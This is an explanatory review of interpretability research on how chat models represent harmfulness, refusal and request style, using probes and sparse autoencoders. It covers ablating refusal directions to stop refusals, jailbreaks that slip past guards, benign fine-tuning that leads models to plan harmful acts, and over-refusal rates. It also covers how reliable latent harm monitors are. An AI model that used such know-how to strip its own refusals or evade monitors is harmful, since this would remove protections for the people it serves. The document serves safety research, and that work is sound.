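# Sparse autoencoder features and nonlinear probes for harmfulness, refusal and request style: how stable they are and whether models use them

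## Probes, sparse autoencoders and the three concepts they are asked to tell apart

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. AI safety researchers examine activations for information that the reply may not show, such as whether the model represents a request as harmful. They mainly use two tools, probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A probe is a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. An SAE is a second neural network, trained without labels, that breaks each activation into a few active units from a large dictionary.

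It is hard to distinguish harmfulness, refusal and blunt wording with either probes or sparse autoencoders, because the three usually occur together. Chat models refuse most harmful requests, and most harmful requests in research datasets state their aim bluntly. A detector for any one of the three will therefore look like a good detector for the other two, and researchers need specially built tests to separate them. Even if those tests succeed, they don't show whether the same internal signal reappears when researchers retrain the tool or the developer updates the model, or whether the model's behaviour depends on that signal.

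### Activations, layers and token positions

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used in experiments, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Google's Gemma 2 models have 26, 42 or 46 layers, depending on size. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released a large set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for these models.

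Each layer adds something to the vector at each token. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer $l$ and token $i$ in two steps:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from the tokens up to and including $i$. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, then processes each token separately. Both steps read from and add to a running total called the residual stream. Earlier layers can affect later ones only through this stream, so it is a natural place to look for a concept that later layers might use. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. An "activation", written $x$, is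 the list of numbers at one layer and one token.

The choice of token matters because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The request's last token is therefore the first at which the model can represent the whole request. A few formatting tokens from the chat template follow, which end the user's turn and begin the model's, and these are the same for every request. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) point out in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* that the model predicts the first token of its reply at the template's last token, so whatever decides that first token must be readable there in the final layer. Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that harmfulness shows mainly at the request's last token and refusal mainly at the template's last token.

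### Harmfulness, refusal and request style

A request is harmful if fulfilling it would help cause harm, however it is worded. Refusal is when the model declines to do what the user asked. Request style is how the request is worded: its trigger words, its imperative phrasing, and how openly it states its aim.

Harmfulness, refusal and request style can each occur without the other two. A user might politely ask for help with an affectionate note that will get their grandmother to read out the code her bank has just texted her, and the model might write it. The request is harmful, but its style is gentle and the model has not refused. Refusal occurs alone when a user asks "What did I have for lunch yesterday?" and the model declines because it has no way to know. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases,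 along with requests too incomplete to answer. An aggressive style occurs alone when a user writes "Give me a ruthless plan to destroy my brother at chess" and the model replies with advice on openings.

Harmfulness and style are properties of the request, so an experimenter can write requests with any combination of the two. Refusal is a property of the model's reply, so the experimenter has to run the model to find out whether it refuses. The result also depends on the model. Mishra and colleagues tested fifteen open models, and for every pair there were between 115 and 317 prompts that one model refused and the other didn't.

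The labels match the definitions only roughly. Researchers usually take the harm label from the dataset a prompt came from. A refusal probe in practice detects whatever the labeling procedure marks as refusal, and that procedure varies between papers. Mishra and colleagues searched the first 256 tokens of each reply for phrases on a fixed list. This common method misses replies that hedge or decline in other words. Joad and colleagues used WildGuard, a trained refusal classifier.

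### Directions and probes

The simplest way to look for a concept is to collect activations from two sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. With a harmful set $D_{\text{harm}}$ and a harmless set $D_{\text{safe}}$, the difference in means is

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harm}}} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{safe}}} x(p)$$

where $x(p)$ is the activation for prompt $p$ at a chosen layer and token. The result is a direction in activation space. Dividing it by its length gives a vector of length one, $\hat{r}$, and the product $\hat{r} \cdot x$ measures how far an activation lies along it. The method needs little data. Joad and colleagues used 32 prompts per class. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) used 450 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and 450 harmless ones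 from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

A linear probe also multiplies the activation by a vector, but an optimiser chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so as to predict the labels:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + b)$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the probe flags the prompt when that value passes a threshold. The probe's weights can differ from the difference in means, even when both are computed from the same prompts. The difference in means points in the direction where the two averages are furthest apart, while training may produce weights that favour a direction where the gap is smaller but the activations vary less from prompt to prompt.

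A nonlinear probe can draw a curved or many-sided boundary. The version that Mishra and colleagues used is a network with one hidden layer:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + c) + b\big)$$

Here $A$, $c$, $v$ and $b$ are fitted values, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a probe can represent rules that a linear one cannot, such as "flag the prompt if exactly one of two properties is present" when each property has its own direction. It can also learn a more complicated shortcut that works on the training prompts, so if it scores higher than the linear probe, that result needs checking on prompts of a different kind.

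The usual measure for comparing detectors is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUROC is convenient because it does not depend on a threshold, but a monitor in use needs one.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is based on a guess about how models store information. A layer seems to represent more properties than its vectors have dimensions by giving the properties overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives superposition as the suspected reason single neurons respond to unrelated things. If only a few properties are present at each token, an SAE with many more units than the activation has dimensions might be able to separate them.

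The network has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list $f$ of unit values, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$f = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each unit is a latent. Latent $j$ has a value $f_j$, which says how active it is, and a decoder vector $d_j$, the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which says what it contributes to the rebuilt activation. Training minimises a sum of two terms:

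$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises having many active latents. Fewer active latents generally mean a worse reconstruction, so reducing one term tends to increase the other.

SAE variants differ mainly in the function $\phi$. A ReLU autoencoder sets negative values to zero and usually gets its sparsity from a penalty on the sum of the latent values (L1), which also shrinks the remaining nonzero values. A TopK autoencoder, used in Gao and colleagues' *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so its loss needs no sparsity term. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU autoencoder for language models. It fits a separate threshold for each latent, sets values below the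 threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Its loss penalizes the number of active latents (L0).

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with about 16,000 to a million latents on Google's Gemma 3 models, aiming for 10 to 150 active latents at a time. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists a version for the chat-tuned models of every SAE trained on a base model, which matters here because refusal is a behaviour of chat models. It also reports that the team has made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

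Older papers use "feature" both for a unit of the SAE and for the property that unit is supposed to capture. Lieberum and colleagues call the unit a "latent" and reserve "feature" for a property of the model's own representation. The distinction matters because a latent that is active on harmful requests may capture harmfulness, only part of it, or something that often accompanies it.

### Ablation and steering

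Probes and SAEs read activations. To find out whether the model uses what they read, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Ablation removes a direction by subtracting the activation's projection onto it, and steering adds a multiple of the direction:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r} \qquad \text{(ablation)}$$

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\hat{r} \qquad \text{(steering)}$$

Suppose the vectors have two numbers instead of thousands, with $x = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$. Ablation gives $(0, 4)$, and steering with $\alpha = 2$ gives $(5, 4)$. Both leave the component at right angles to $\hat{r}$ unchanged. Wollschläger and colleagues follow the common practice of ablating the direction at every layer, so that later layers cannot reintroduce it, but adding or subtracting it at only one layer.

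The steering strength $\alpha$ can only be interpreted relative to the typical length of the activations at the point of intervention, because activation lengths differ by orders of magnitude between layers and parts of a network. Joad and colleagues used $\alpha = 100$ for one Gemma model and $\alpha = 2.5$ for one Llama model, after searching for a strength that made the model refuse harmful prompts without refusing too many harmless ones.

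The same operations work on latents. To steer with latent $j$, researchers add a multiple of its decoder vector $d_j$ to the activation. To ablate it, they can encode the activation, set $f_j$ to zero, decode, and replace the original activation with the result. But the reconstruction is imperfect, and even small errors in the residual stream can noticeably worsen the model's predictions. Subtracting only $f_j d_j$ from the original activation avoids this problem.

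### One direction for refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) shaped the current question of what these tools detect. Arditi and colleagues used difference in means to find a single direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Ablating this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

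*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, the write-up of a short research project, sketches a mechanism for refusal. In this account, the model computes whether to refuse in its early and middle layers, then writes the result into the residual stream along the refusal direction. Later layers use that signal to produce the refusal text. The project examined the first stage in a small Gemma model. In one example, adding an SAE latent for sexual content at layer 5 made the model refuse the prompt "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", which it normally answers, and the refusal cited sexually explicit content. The experiment covered three hand-written prompts, so it illustrates the mechanism more than it tests it.

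Arditi and colleagues computed their single "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, and they acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger". Zhao and colleagues later extracted a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions for which intervening on one does not disturb the others, as well as cones of directions that all control refusal. Joad and colleagues found different directions for different kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way.

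### Why a perfect score can be uninformative

Suppose a researcher trains probes on 500 harmful requests, all bluntly worded and all refused by the model, and 500 harmless requests, all softly worded and all answered. The researcher labels the set three times, for harmfulness, refusal and unsafe style. The three sets of labels are identical, so the same fitting procedure returns the same probe each time, with the same accuracy for all three concepts. Testing the probe on more requests of these two kinds will not show which concept it detects.

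A difference in means can't separate the three concepts either. If each concept adds its own vector to the activation, the resulting direction is the sum of the three vectors. These 1,000 requests don't determine how much each concept contributed, and one could account for the whole direction.

Three yes-or-no properties make eight combinations, and the training set covers two:

| Harmful | Refused | Unsafe style | Mild example | Concept that differs from the other two |
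|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | "Write a threatening text to scare my neighbour"; the model refuses | none (training set) |
| no | no | no | "Could you suggest a quick soup?"; the model answers | none (training set) |
| yes | no | no | The polite note to get a grandmother's bank code; the model writes it | harmfulness |
| no | yes | yes | "How do I kill a frozen program?"; the model refuses | harmfulness |
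| no | yes | no | "What did I have for lunch yesterday?"; the model declines | refusal |
| yes | no | yes | The threatening text; the model writes it | refusal |
| no | no | yes | The ruthless chess plan; the model answers | style |
| yes | yes | no | The polite note; the model declines | style |

If the researcher could be certain that a probe tracks exactly one of the three concepts, two rows would be enough to tell which one, as long as each row separates a different concept from the other two. For example, given the polite note that the model writes and the lunch question that it declines, a harmfulness probe flags only the note, a refusal probe flags only the lunch question, and a style probe flags neither.

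That certainty is rarely available. A probe that reacts only when all three properties are present would also flag neither, and would pass for a style probe. With two of the eight rows fixed by training, the other six can come out in $2^6 = 64$ ways, so 64 different rules fit the training set perfectly, and only three of them are the pure ones. Telling all of them apart takes all six remaining rows. (The XSTest benchmark, a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, supplies material for two of them.)

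Real training sets are similar to the invented one. To reproduce Latent Guard, the harm detector that Zhao and colleagues built, Mishra and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests that each model refused and 100 harmless requests that it answered. Some of the harmless requests came from XSTest, which weakens the link between harm and style, but harm and refusal remain perfectly correlated. Test sets can separate harm from refusal. Joad and colleagues assembled 200 prompts, 50 for each combination of harmful or harmless with refused or answered, but did not control for style.

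SAEs are trained without labels, but the confound remains because researchers use labels to pick out the relevant latents. Joad and colleagues ranked latents by how much more often they are active on prompts that the model correctly refuses than on harmless prompts that it answers. For the safety categories, the two groups differ in harmfulness as well as in refusal, so a latent for either one would rank high.

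### Four separate claims

Reports of a "harmfulness feature" or a "refusal latent" can bundle together four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that a concept is readable, meaning that a detector can predict it from activations on prompts outside the training set. A high AUROC supports this, but the prompts' wording alone may be enough to produce one. Mishra and colleagues therefore trained a word-frequency classifier, which uses no activations, on the same examples. A probe that does no better than such a classifier may still be detecting harmfulness, but its score isn't evidence that the activations contain more information about harmfulness than the text does.

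Researchers need the six mixed rows of the table to show that the concept is distinct from the other two. Even high accuracy on ordinary data is not enough, because harm and refusal are strongly correlated there in any well-aligned model.

A feature is stable if repeating the analysis finds it again. A standard linear probe has a single best solution, so refitting it to the same activations changes nothing, but it may not work on new prompts or new models. One test is to fit a probe on one model and apply this frozen probe to an updated version. An SAE can change even when the data stay the same, because training from another random start yields a somewhat different dictionary. Seed stability measures how often a similar latent reappears across these starts. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs from several random starts for one configuration in each group, so others can check this directly.

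Testing the last claim, that the model uses the feature, requires an intervention. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, shows that a feature can be easy to read yet have little effect on the output, on a task unrelated to safety. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives the other an object, so the correct next word is the recipient's name. Some SAE latents responded strongly to particular names, and ablating one weakened the model's preference for the matching name. Yet with fifteen of them ablated together, the model still chose correctly on 98% of test prompts. The latents most selective for one name tended to have smaller causal effects. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the latents stayed active in the same pattern but influenced the output less, so a monitor built on them would have seemed to work as before.

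Ablation and steering also support different conclusions. If removing a direction stops refusals, the model needed that direction to refuse, at least in the cases tested. If adding the direction causes refusals, the direction is enough to produce them, but adding it strongly may trigger behaviour that the model normally produces by a different mechanism. Joad and colleagues therefore present their interventions as tests of whether refusal directions are relevant, and do not claim to have shown that these directions mediate refusal.

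## Harmfulness and refusal read at two points in the prompt

To tell a harmfulness signal from a refusal signal, researchers need two uncommon kinds of cases, harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao and colleagues, uses these cases to compare activations at the request's last token with activations at the template's last token. They chose those two tokens after noticing that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when the formatting tokens after the request were missing. Something that matters for refusal seems to happen at those formatting tokens, even though they are the same for every request.

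### Four groups of requests

Zhao and colleagues sorted straightforward requests, with no jailbreak tricks in them, by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused. The two usual groups, refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, served as reference clusters. For each request in the two unusual groups, they measured which cluster its activation was closer to:

$$s(x) = \cos(x,\, c_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(x,\, c_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

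Here $c$ is the average activation of a cluster, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A positive score means the request's activation is closer to those of the refused harmful requests.

If activations at a token cluster by harmfulness, harmful requests that the model answered should score positive, and harmless requests that it refused should score negative. If they cluster by refusal, both signs should be reversed. The harmfulness pattern appeared at the request's last token and the refusal pattern at the template's last token. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens and the last few tokens of the request. Only the request's last token showed the harmfulness pattern for both groups in every model.

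Each of these comparisons takes place at a single token, so a general difference between tokens can't produce the result. But Zhao and colleagues raise another explanation for the clusters at the template's last token. The model may have misjudged some requests, for example by taking a harmful request for a harmless one and answering it for that reason. The activations would then still cluster by harmfulness, but as the model assessed it. Cluster positions alone cannot rule this out, so Zhao and colleagues turned to steering.

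### The reply inversion task

The harmfulness direction in this work is the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests at the request's last token. The refusal direction is taken from the template's last token, following Arditi and colleagues. Their cosine similarity in Llama 2 is only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues' slides. But adding either direction to the activations of a harmless request makes Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse it, so refusal rates can't show whether the two directions represent different things.

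Reply inversion is a prompt in which "this is harmful" and "refuse" call for opposite words. It works as follows:

1. Put the request into a sentence that begins "User wants to", then ask whether the prompt could cause harm. Tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
2. Record the answer without steering. It should be "No" for a harmless request and "Certainly" for a harmful one.
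3. Steer with one of the two directions and record the answer again.
4. Compare the answers. A direction that carries harmfulness should turn "No" into "Certainly" for a harmless request. A direction that promotes refusal words should favour "No", whatever the request is.

The slides give one example of each kind:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
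| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

In the harmless case, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is weak evidence on its own, because a direction with no effect would also leave "No" in place. The harmful case is more informative, because the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", whereas adding more harmfulness should have kept "Certainly". The harmfulness direction's effect is also hard to explain as a preference for certain words, since the same direction normally makes models decline but here produced a word that usually opens a helpful reply.

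A reader of the study's LessWrong post objected that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal, since a model that refused would decline to answer. The author conceded much of this, describing the refusal direction as mainly a functional label for something that directly elicits refusal tokens. The author added that without the forced choice, the model sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes says something like "No". The objection doesn't undermine the result for the harmfulness direction, but it does mean that the task gives better evidence of what the refusal direction doesn't represent than of what it does.

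Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. In the exploratory report *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace saw similar variation when they computed directions for seven kinds of harm in Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints. The directions were related but never merged into one, and the direction for privacy violations stayed farthest from the rest. A single "harmfulness direction" is therefore an average that depends on the mix of harms in the prompts.

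### Latent Guard

If harmfulness is readable at the request's last token even when the model fails to refuse, the model's own activations can be used to filter requests. Latent Guard does this by checking whether a request's activation falls in the harmful or the harmless cluster, without a second model or a generated reply.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to detect unsafe content. The test cases were harmful requests that got past the chat models using adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates, harmless requests that the models refused, and harmful requests that they answered. On persuasion prompts with Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 17.8% of the time. On the other cases, Latent Guard was competitive with Llama Guard 3 and sometimes better.

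Every persuasion prompt is harmful, so accuracy on these prompts is the share that the detector flags, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. The refused harmless requests would reveal such a detector, and Latent Guard did particularly well on them too.

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests. Refusals went away, but the harmfulness signal barely changed.

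### What benign fine-tuning changes

Companies routinely fine-tune chat models on their own data, and this can make a model less likely to refuse even when no one intends an attack and the data contain nothing harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) starts with an example in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses to give instructions for robbing a bank. After 200 training steps on 1,600 everyday instructions from Alpaca, the model begins to plan the robbery. It still refuses after the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

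Refusal rates don't show whether fine-tuning on Alpaca erased the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests or left the distinction in place and changed how the model uses it.

Cao and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. One of the eight is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. They trained each model on five benign datasets with three random seeds per dataset. These 120 versions used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For the other 18 versions, they trained all the weights of two of the models on three of the datasets. An LLM judge decided whether each answer to a harmful request complied. Cao and colleagues count refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points over the original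 model, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions.

For each original model, they fitted a linear probe at every layer and at both tokens, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. They then froze the probes and tested them on the fine-tuned versions with 288 other requests of each kind. Freezing them showed whether the original readout still worked, since refitted probes could succeed even if fine-tuning had moved the information.

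At the request's last token, the frozen probe separated harmful from harmless requests in all 138 versions, with a lowest AUROC of 0.9987. It scored 0.9992 on a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. In the versions with weakened refusal, a typical activation at this token moved by about half the distance between the original harmful and harmless averages, but the two kinds of request stayed separated along the probe's direction.

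At the template's last token, however, harmful requests drifted toward the harmless side, while harmless requests did not move. In the versions that weakened refusal, the probe at its original threshold still flagged no harmless requests but missed a median of 39% of harmful ones, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token.

### How much separation is left

AUROC is so close to 1 here that it hides most of the change. Even at the template's last token it never fell below 0.981. Cao and colleagues therefore measured how far apart the probe's scores for the two classes were, relative to their spread:

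$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score of a class and $\sigma$ is the pooled standard deviation. Retention is 1 if the frozen probe separates the classes as well as before. It can fall because the gap between the averages shrinks, because the scores spread out, or both. Where refusal weakened, the gap at the template's last token shrank to a median of 0.53 of its original size and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30:

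$$\text{retention} \approx \frac{0.53}{1.30} \approx 0.41$$

The reported median retention is 0.38. This is a median of ratios, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the medians.

A monitor with a fixed threshold can fail even when harmful requests still almost always score higher than harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose that harmless requests originally score 0 on average and harmful ones 10, with a spread of 1 and a threshold at 5. After fine-tuning, the harmful average is 5.3 and the spread is 1.3, so $d'$ falls from 10 to about 4.1. If the scores follow a bell curve, about four in ten harmful requests now fall below the threshold, close to the 39% that Cao and colleagues observed. Yet a random harmful request still outscores a random harmless one about 99.8% of the time, so the monitor's AUROC would barely change.

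Median retention at this token was 0.87 in versions that kept refusal. Within each of the eight models, every version with weakened refusal had lower retention than every version that kept it. Across all 138 versions, the rank correlation between retention and the rise in harmful compliance was −0.87 at this token and 0.16 at the request's last token.

The drift also differed from request to request. On a scale where the original model's harmless average is 0 and its harmful average is 1, harmful requests that the fine-tuned models answered had a median score of 0.39 at the template's last token, and those they still refused had a median of 0.62. At the request's last token, the answered ones were still at 0.95. The original model's scores were poor at predicting which requests would be answered, so most of these were not borderline cases from the start. In the Alpaca version of Llama, a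 request for tools to scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model answered it. A request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, and the model still declined. Requests with higher scores therefore tended to be refused more often, but the score alone doesn't determine whether the model refuses a particular request.

It also does not work as a measure of refusal across models. Versions of Qwen3-32B whose compliance had risen by 11 to 20 points retained 0.57 to 0.76, while five versions of Gemma whose compliance had risen by at most 8 points retained only 0.42 to 0.50.

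Any fine-tuning might disturb the template's last token, because the model produces the first word of its answer there and fine-tuning trains it on answers. To check this, Cao and colleagues froze a second probe that detected whether a request was longer than the median for its class, a property unrelated to harm. This probe kept nearly all its separation at the request's last token (a median of 0.99), but at the template's last token it fell to 0.72 where refusal held and to 0.58 where refusal weakened. Some of the loss there is thus a general effect of fine-tuning, and that effect is somewhat larger where refusal weakens. But the harmfulness probe kept more of its separation than the length probe where refusal held, and much less where it weakened. The length probe's separation was lower in every weakened version than in every other version for only two of the eight models.

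### From the prompt into the response

Both studies stop at the point where the model starts to write. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked for harmfulness and refusal directions in the response as well. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of reply: refusals of harmful requests, harmful replies to harmful requests (which they obtained by ablating the refusal direction), and ordinary replies to harmless requests. Writing $\bar{h}$ for each average, they defined

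$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}$$

The second difference is a cleaner contrast than the usual refusal direction, because both averages come from replies to harmful requests and only the model's behaviour differs. The first difference still compares different prompts.

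The similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt's two directions are most similar around layer 12 and become less similar in the late layers. At layer 27, each direction in the prompt aligns with its counterpart in the response, while harmfulness and refusal are nearly perpendicular. At layer 12, all four directions overlap heavily, so a researcher who looked only at that layer might well conclude that the model has one safety direction.

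The results for Qwen-2.5-7B are less clean. At layer 27, the response's harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of 0.69, while the prompt's and response's harmfulness directions have a similarity of only 0.31. If concepts organised this space more strongly than positions did, the two harmfulness directions should be the more similar pair.

Chua and colleagues report that the response directions separate in all five model families they tested, while separation in the prompt varies, with Mistral and Qwen the most entangled. They also report a cosine of only 0.05 to 0.17 for Qwen in the prompt across most layers, which is hard to reconcile with Qwen being among the most entangled. They chose the layer for each model with a score that rewards separation between the concepts and alignment within each concept, so the selection method partly produces that pattern at the chosen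 layers.

Their training method, also called HARC, tries to make the two signals occur together. For a harmful request, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the request's last token and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the activation at the template's last token and the refusal direction. The coupling losses are

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

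$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is a margin. With an invented margin of 0.5, a harmful request with $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.6$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.2$ has a loss of 0.3, all of it from the refusal term. Training then pushes the model to raise the refusal signal and leaves the harmfulness signal alone. The same losses apply to the response. Another term trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests, and a penalty keeps its replies to harmless requests close to those of the original model. Because training gradually moves the directions, Chua and colleagues recompute them every 200 steps.

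After HARC training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were more similar in the trained layers. Over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, fell on XSTest from 10.9% to 3.5% for Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% for Qwen. Average scores on five capability tests barely changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised over-refusal to 23.9% for Llama and 33.9% for Qwen. HARC differs from ordinary fine-tuning in both its coupling losses and its penalty for drifting on harmless requests, so the comparison doesn't show which of them kept over-refusal down.

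### Position is partly confounded with concept

According to Chua and colleagues' description of the method, the standard harmfulness and refusal directions are computed from the same harmful and harmless prompts with the same labels, and only the token at which activations are read differs. A low cosine similarity between the directions is therefore poor evidence that they represent two different concepts. Activations at a word in the request differ in many ways from those at a formatting token, so one concept could easily have a different direction at each.

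The four-group comparison and the fine-tuning study both avoid this problem. Cao and colleagues gave the original and fine-tuned models identical requests, so neither the harm in a request nor its wording can explain why its score at the template's last token changed. The scores changed along with the models' refusals. This is better evidence than their test of the original models' probes on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts written to look harmful. The probe at the template's last token flagged 47% to 83% of these prompts, compared with 1% to 6% for the probe at the request's last token. That result fits a refusal signal, since models tend to refuse such prompts, but it fits a style signal equally well.

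Harmfulness can still be read at the template's last token, alongside refusal, so the two signals are not strictly separated by token. At that token, the harmful requests that fine-tuned models answered had moved more than halfway to the harmless side, which agrees with what Zhao and colleagues saw. But the frozen probe could still tell them from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

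### Harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets

A probe can also learn which dataset a request came from. Cao and colleagues took their harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and their harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca. These collections differ in vocabulary, phrasing and length.

Maruyama and Pace show how much such differences can raise a probe's score. They computed harmfulness directions at 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, with harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca. AUROC was already about 0.9 at the earliest checkpoints, including ones near random initialisation. When another language model reworded the test prompts with different vocabulary, AUROC at the early checkpoints dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8. By the end of training, it was high on the reworded prompts too. That result, unlike the near-perfect score on the original prompts, suggests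 that the finished model represents something beyond particular words.

The same caution applies to *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), which separated harmful from harmless instructions in 12 models with a mean AUROC of 0.982. Some were base models, without the later training that teaches a model to refuse, and some were "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed their refusal behaviour. A readout that works in these models can't simply be a refusal signal, though it could still depend partly on wording.

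Cao and colleagues checked their result in several ways. The table gives the median retention for each check, first at the request's last token and then at the template's last token.

| Probe or test set | Request, refusal weakened | Request, refusal kept | Template, refusal weakened | Template, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Linear probe refitted on each version | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
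| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Pairs matched for length | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| XSTest pairs | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Control probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The 202 length-matched pairs rule out length as the explanation, but their vocabulary and phrasing can still differ. XSTest is a harder test because it compares safe prompts that sound alarming with similar unsafe ones. On XSTest, the readout at the request's last token was almost unchanged, and the loss at the template's last token was much smaller than on the main test set, at 0.80 against 0.96. The difference between the two tokens is in the same direction on both sets, but its size on the main test set is probably due partly to the choice of prompts.

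Retention is also a ratio, so a value near 1 means that the probe lost little performance in fine-tuning, however good or bad it was to begin with. On requests from other sources, the probes were noticeably worse even in the original models. AUROC at the request's last token was 0.83 to 0.96 against ordinary requests and 0.67 to 0.93 against OR-Bench-Hard. Cao and colleagues suggest that a monitor at this token keeps working after benign fine-tuning, and their data support that for requests like those the probes were fitted on. On harmful requests from other sources, the probes flagged only 27% to 51% at the original threshold, even before fine-tuning.

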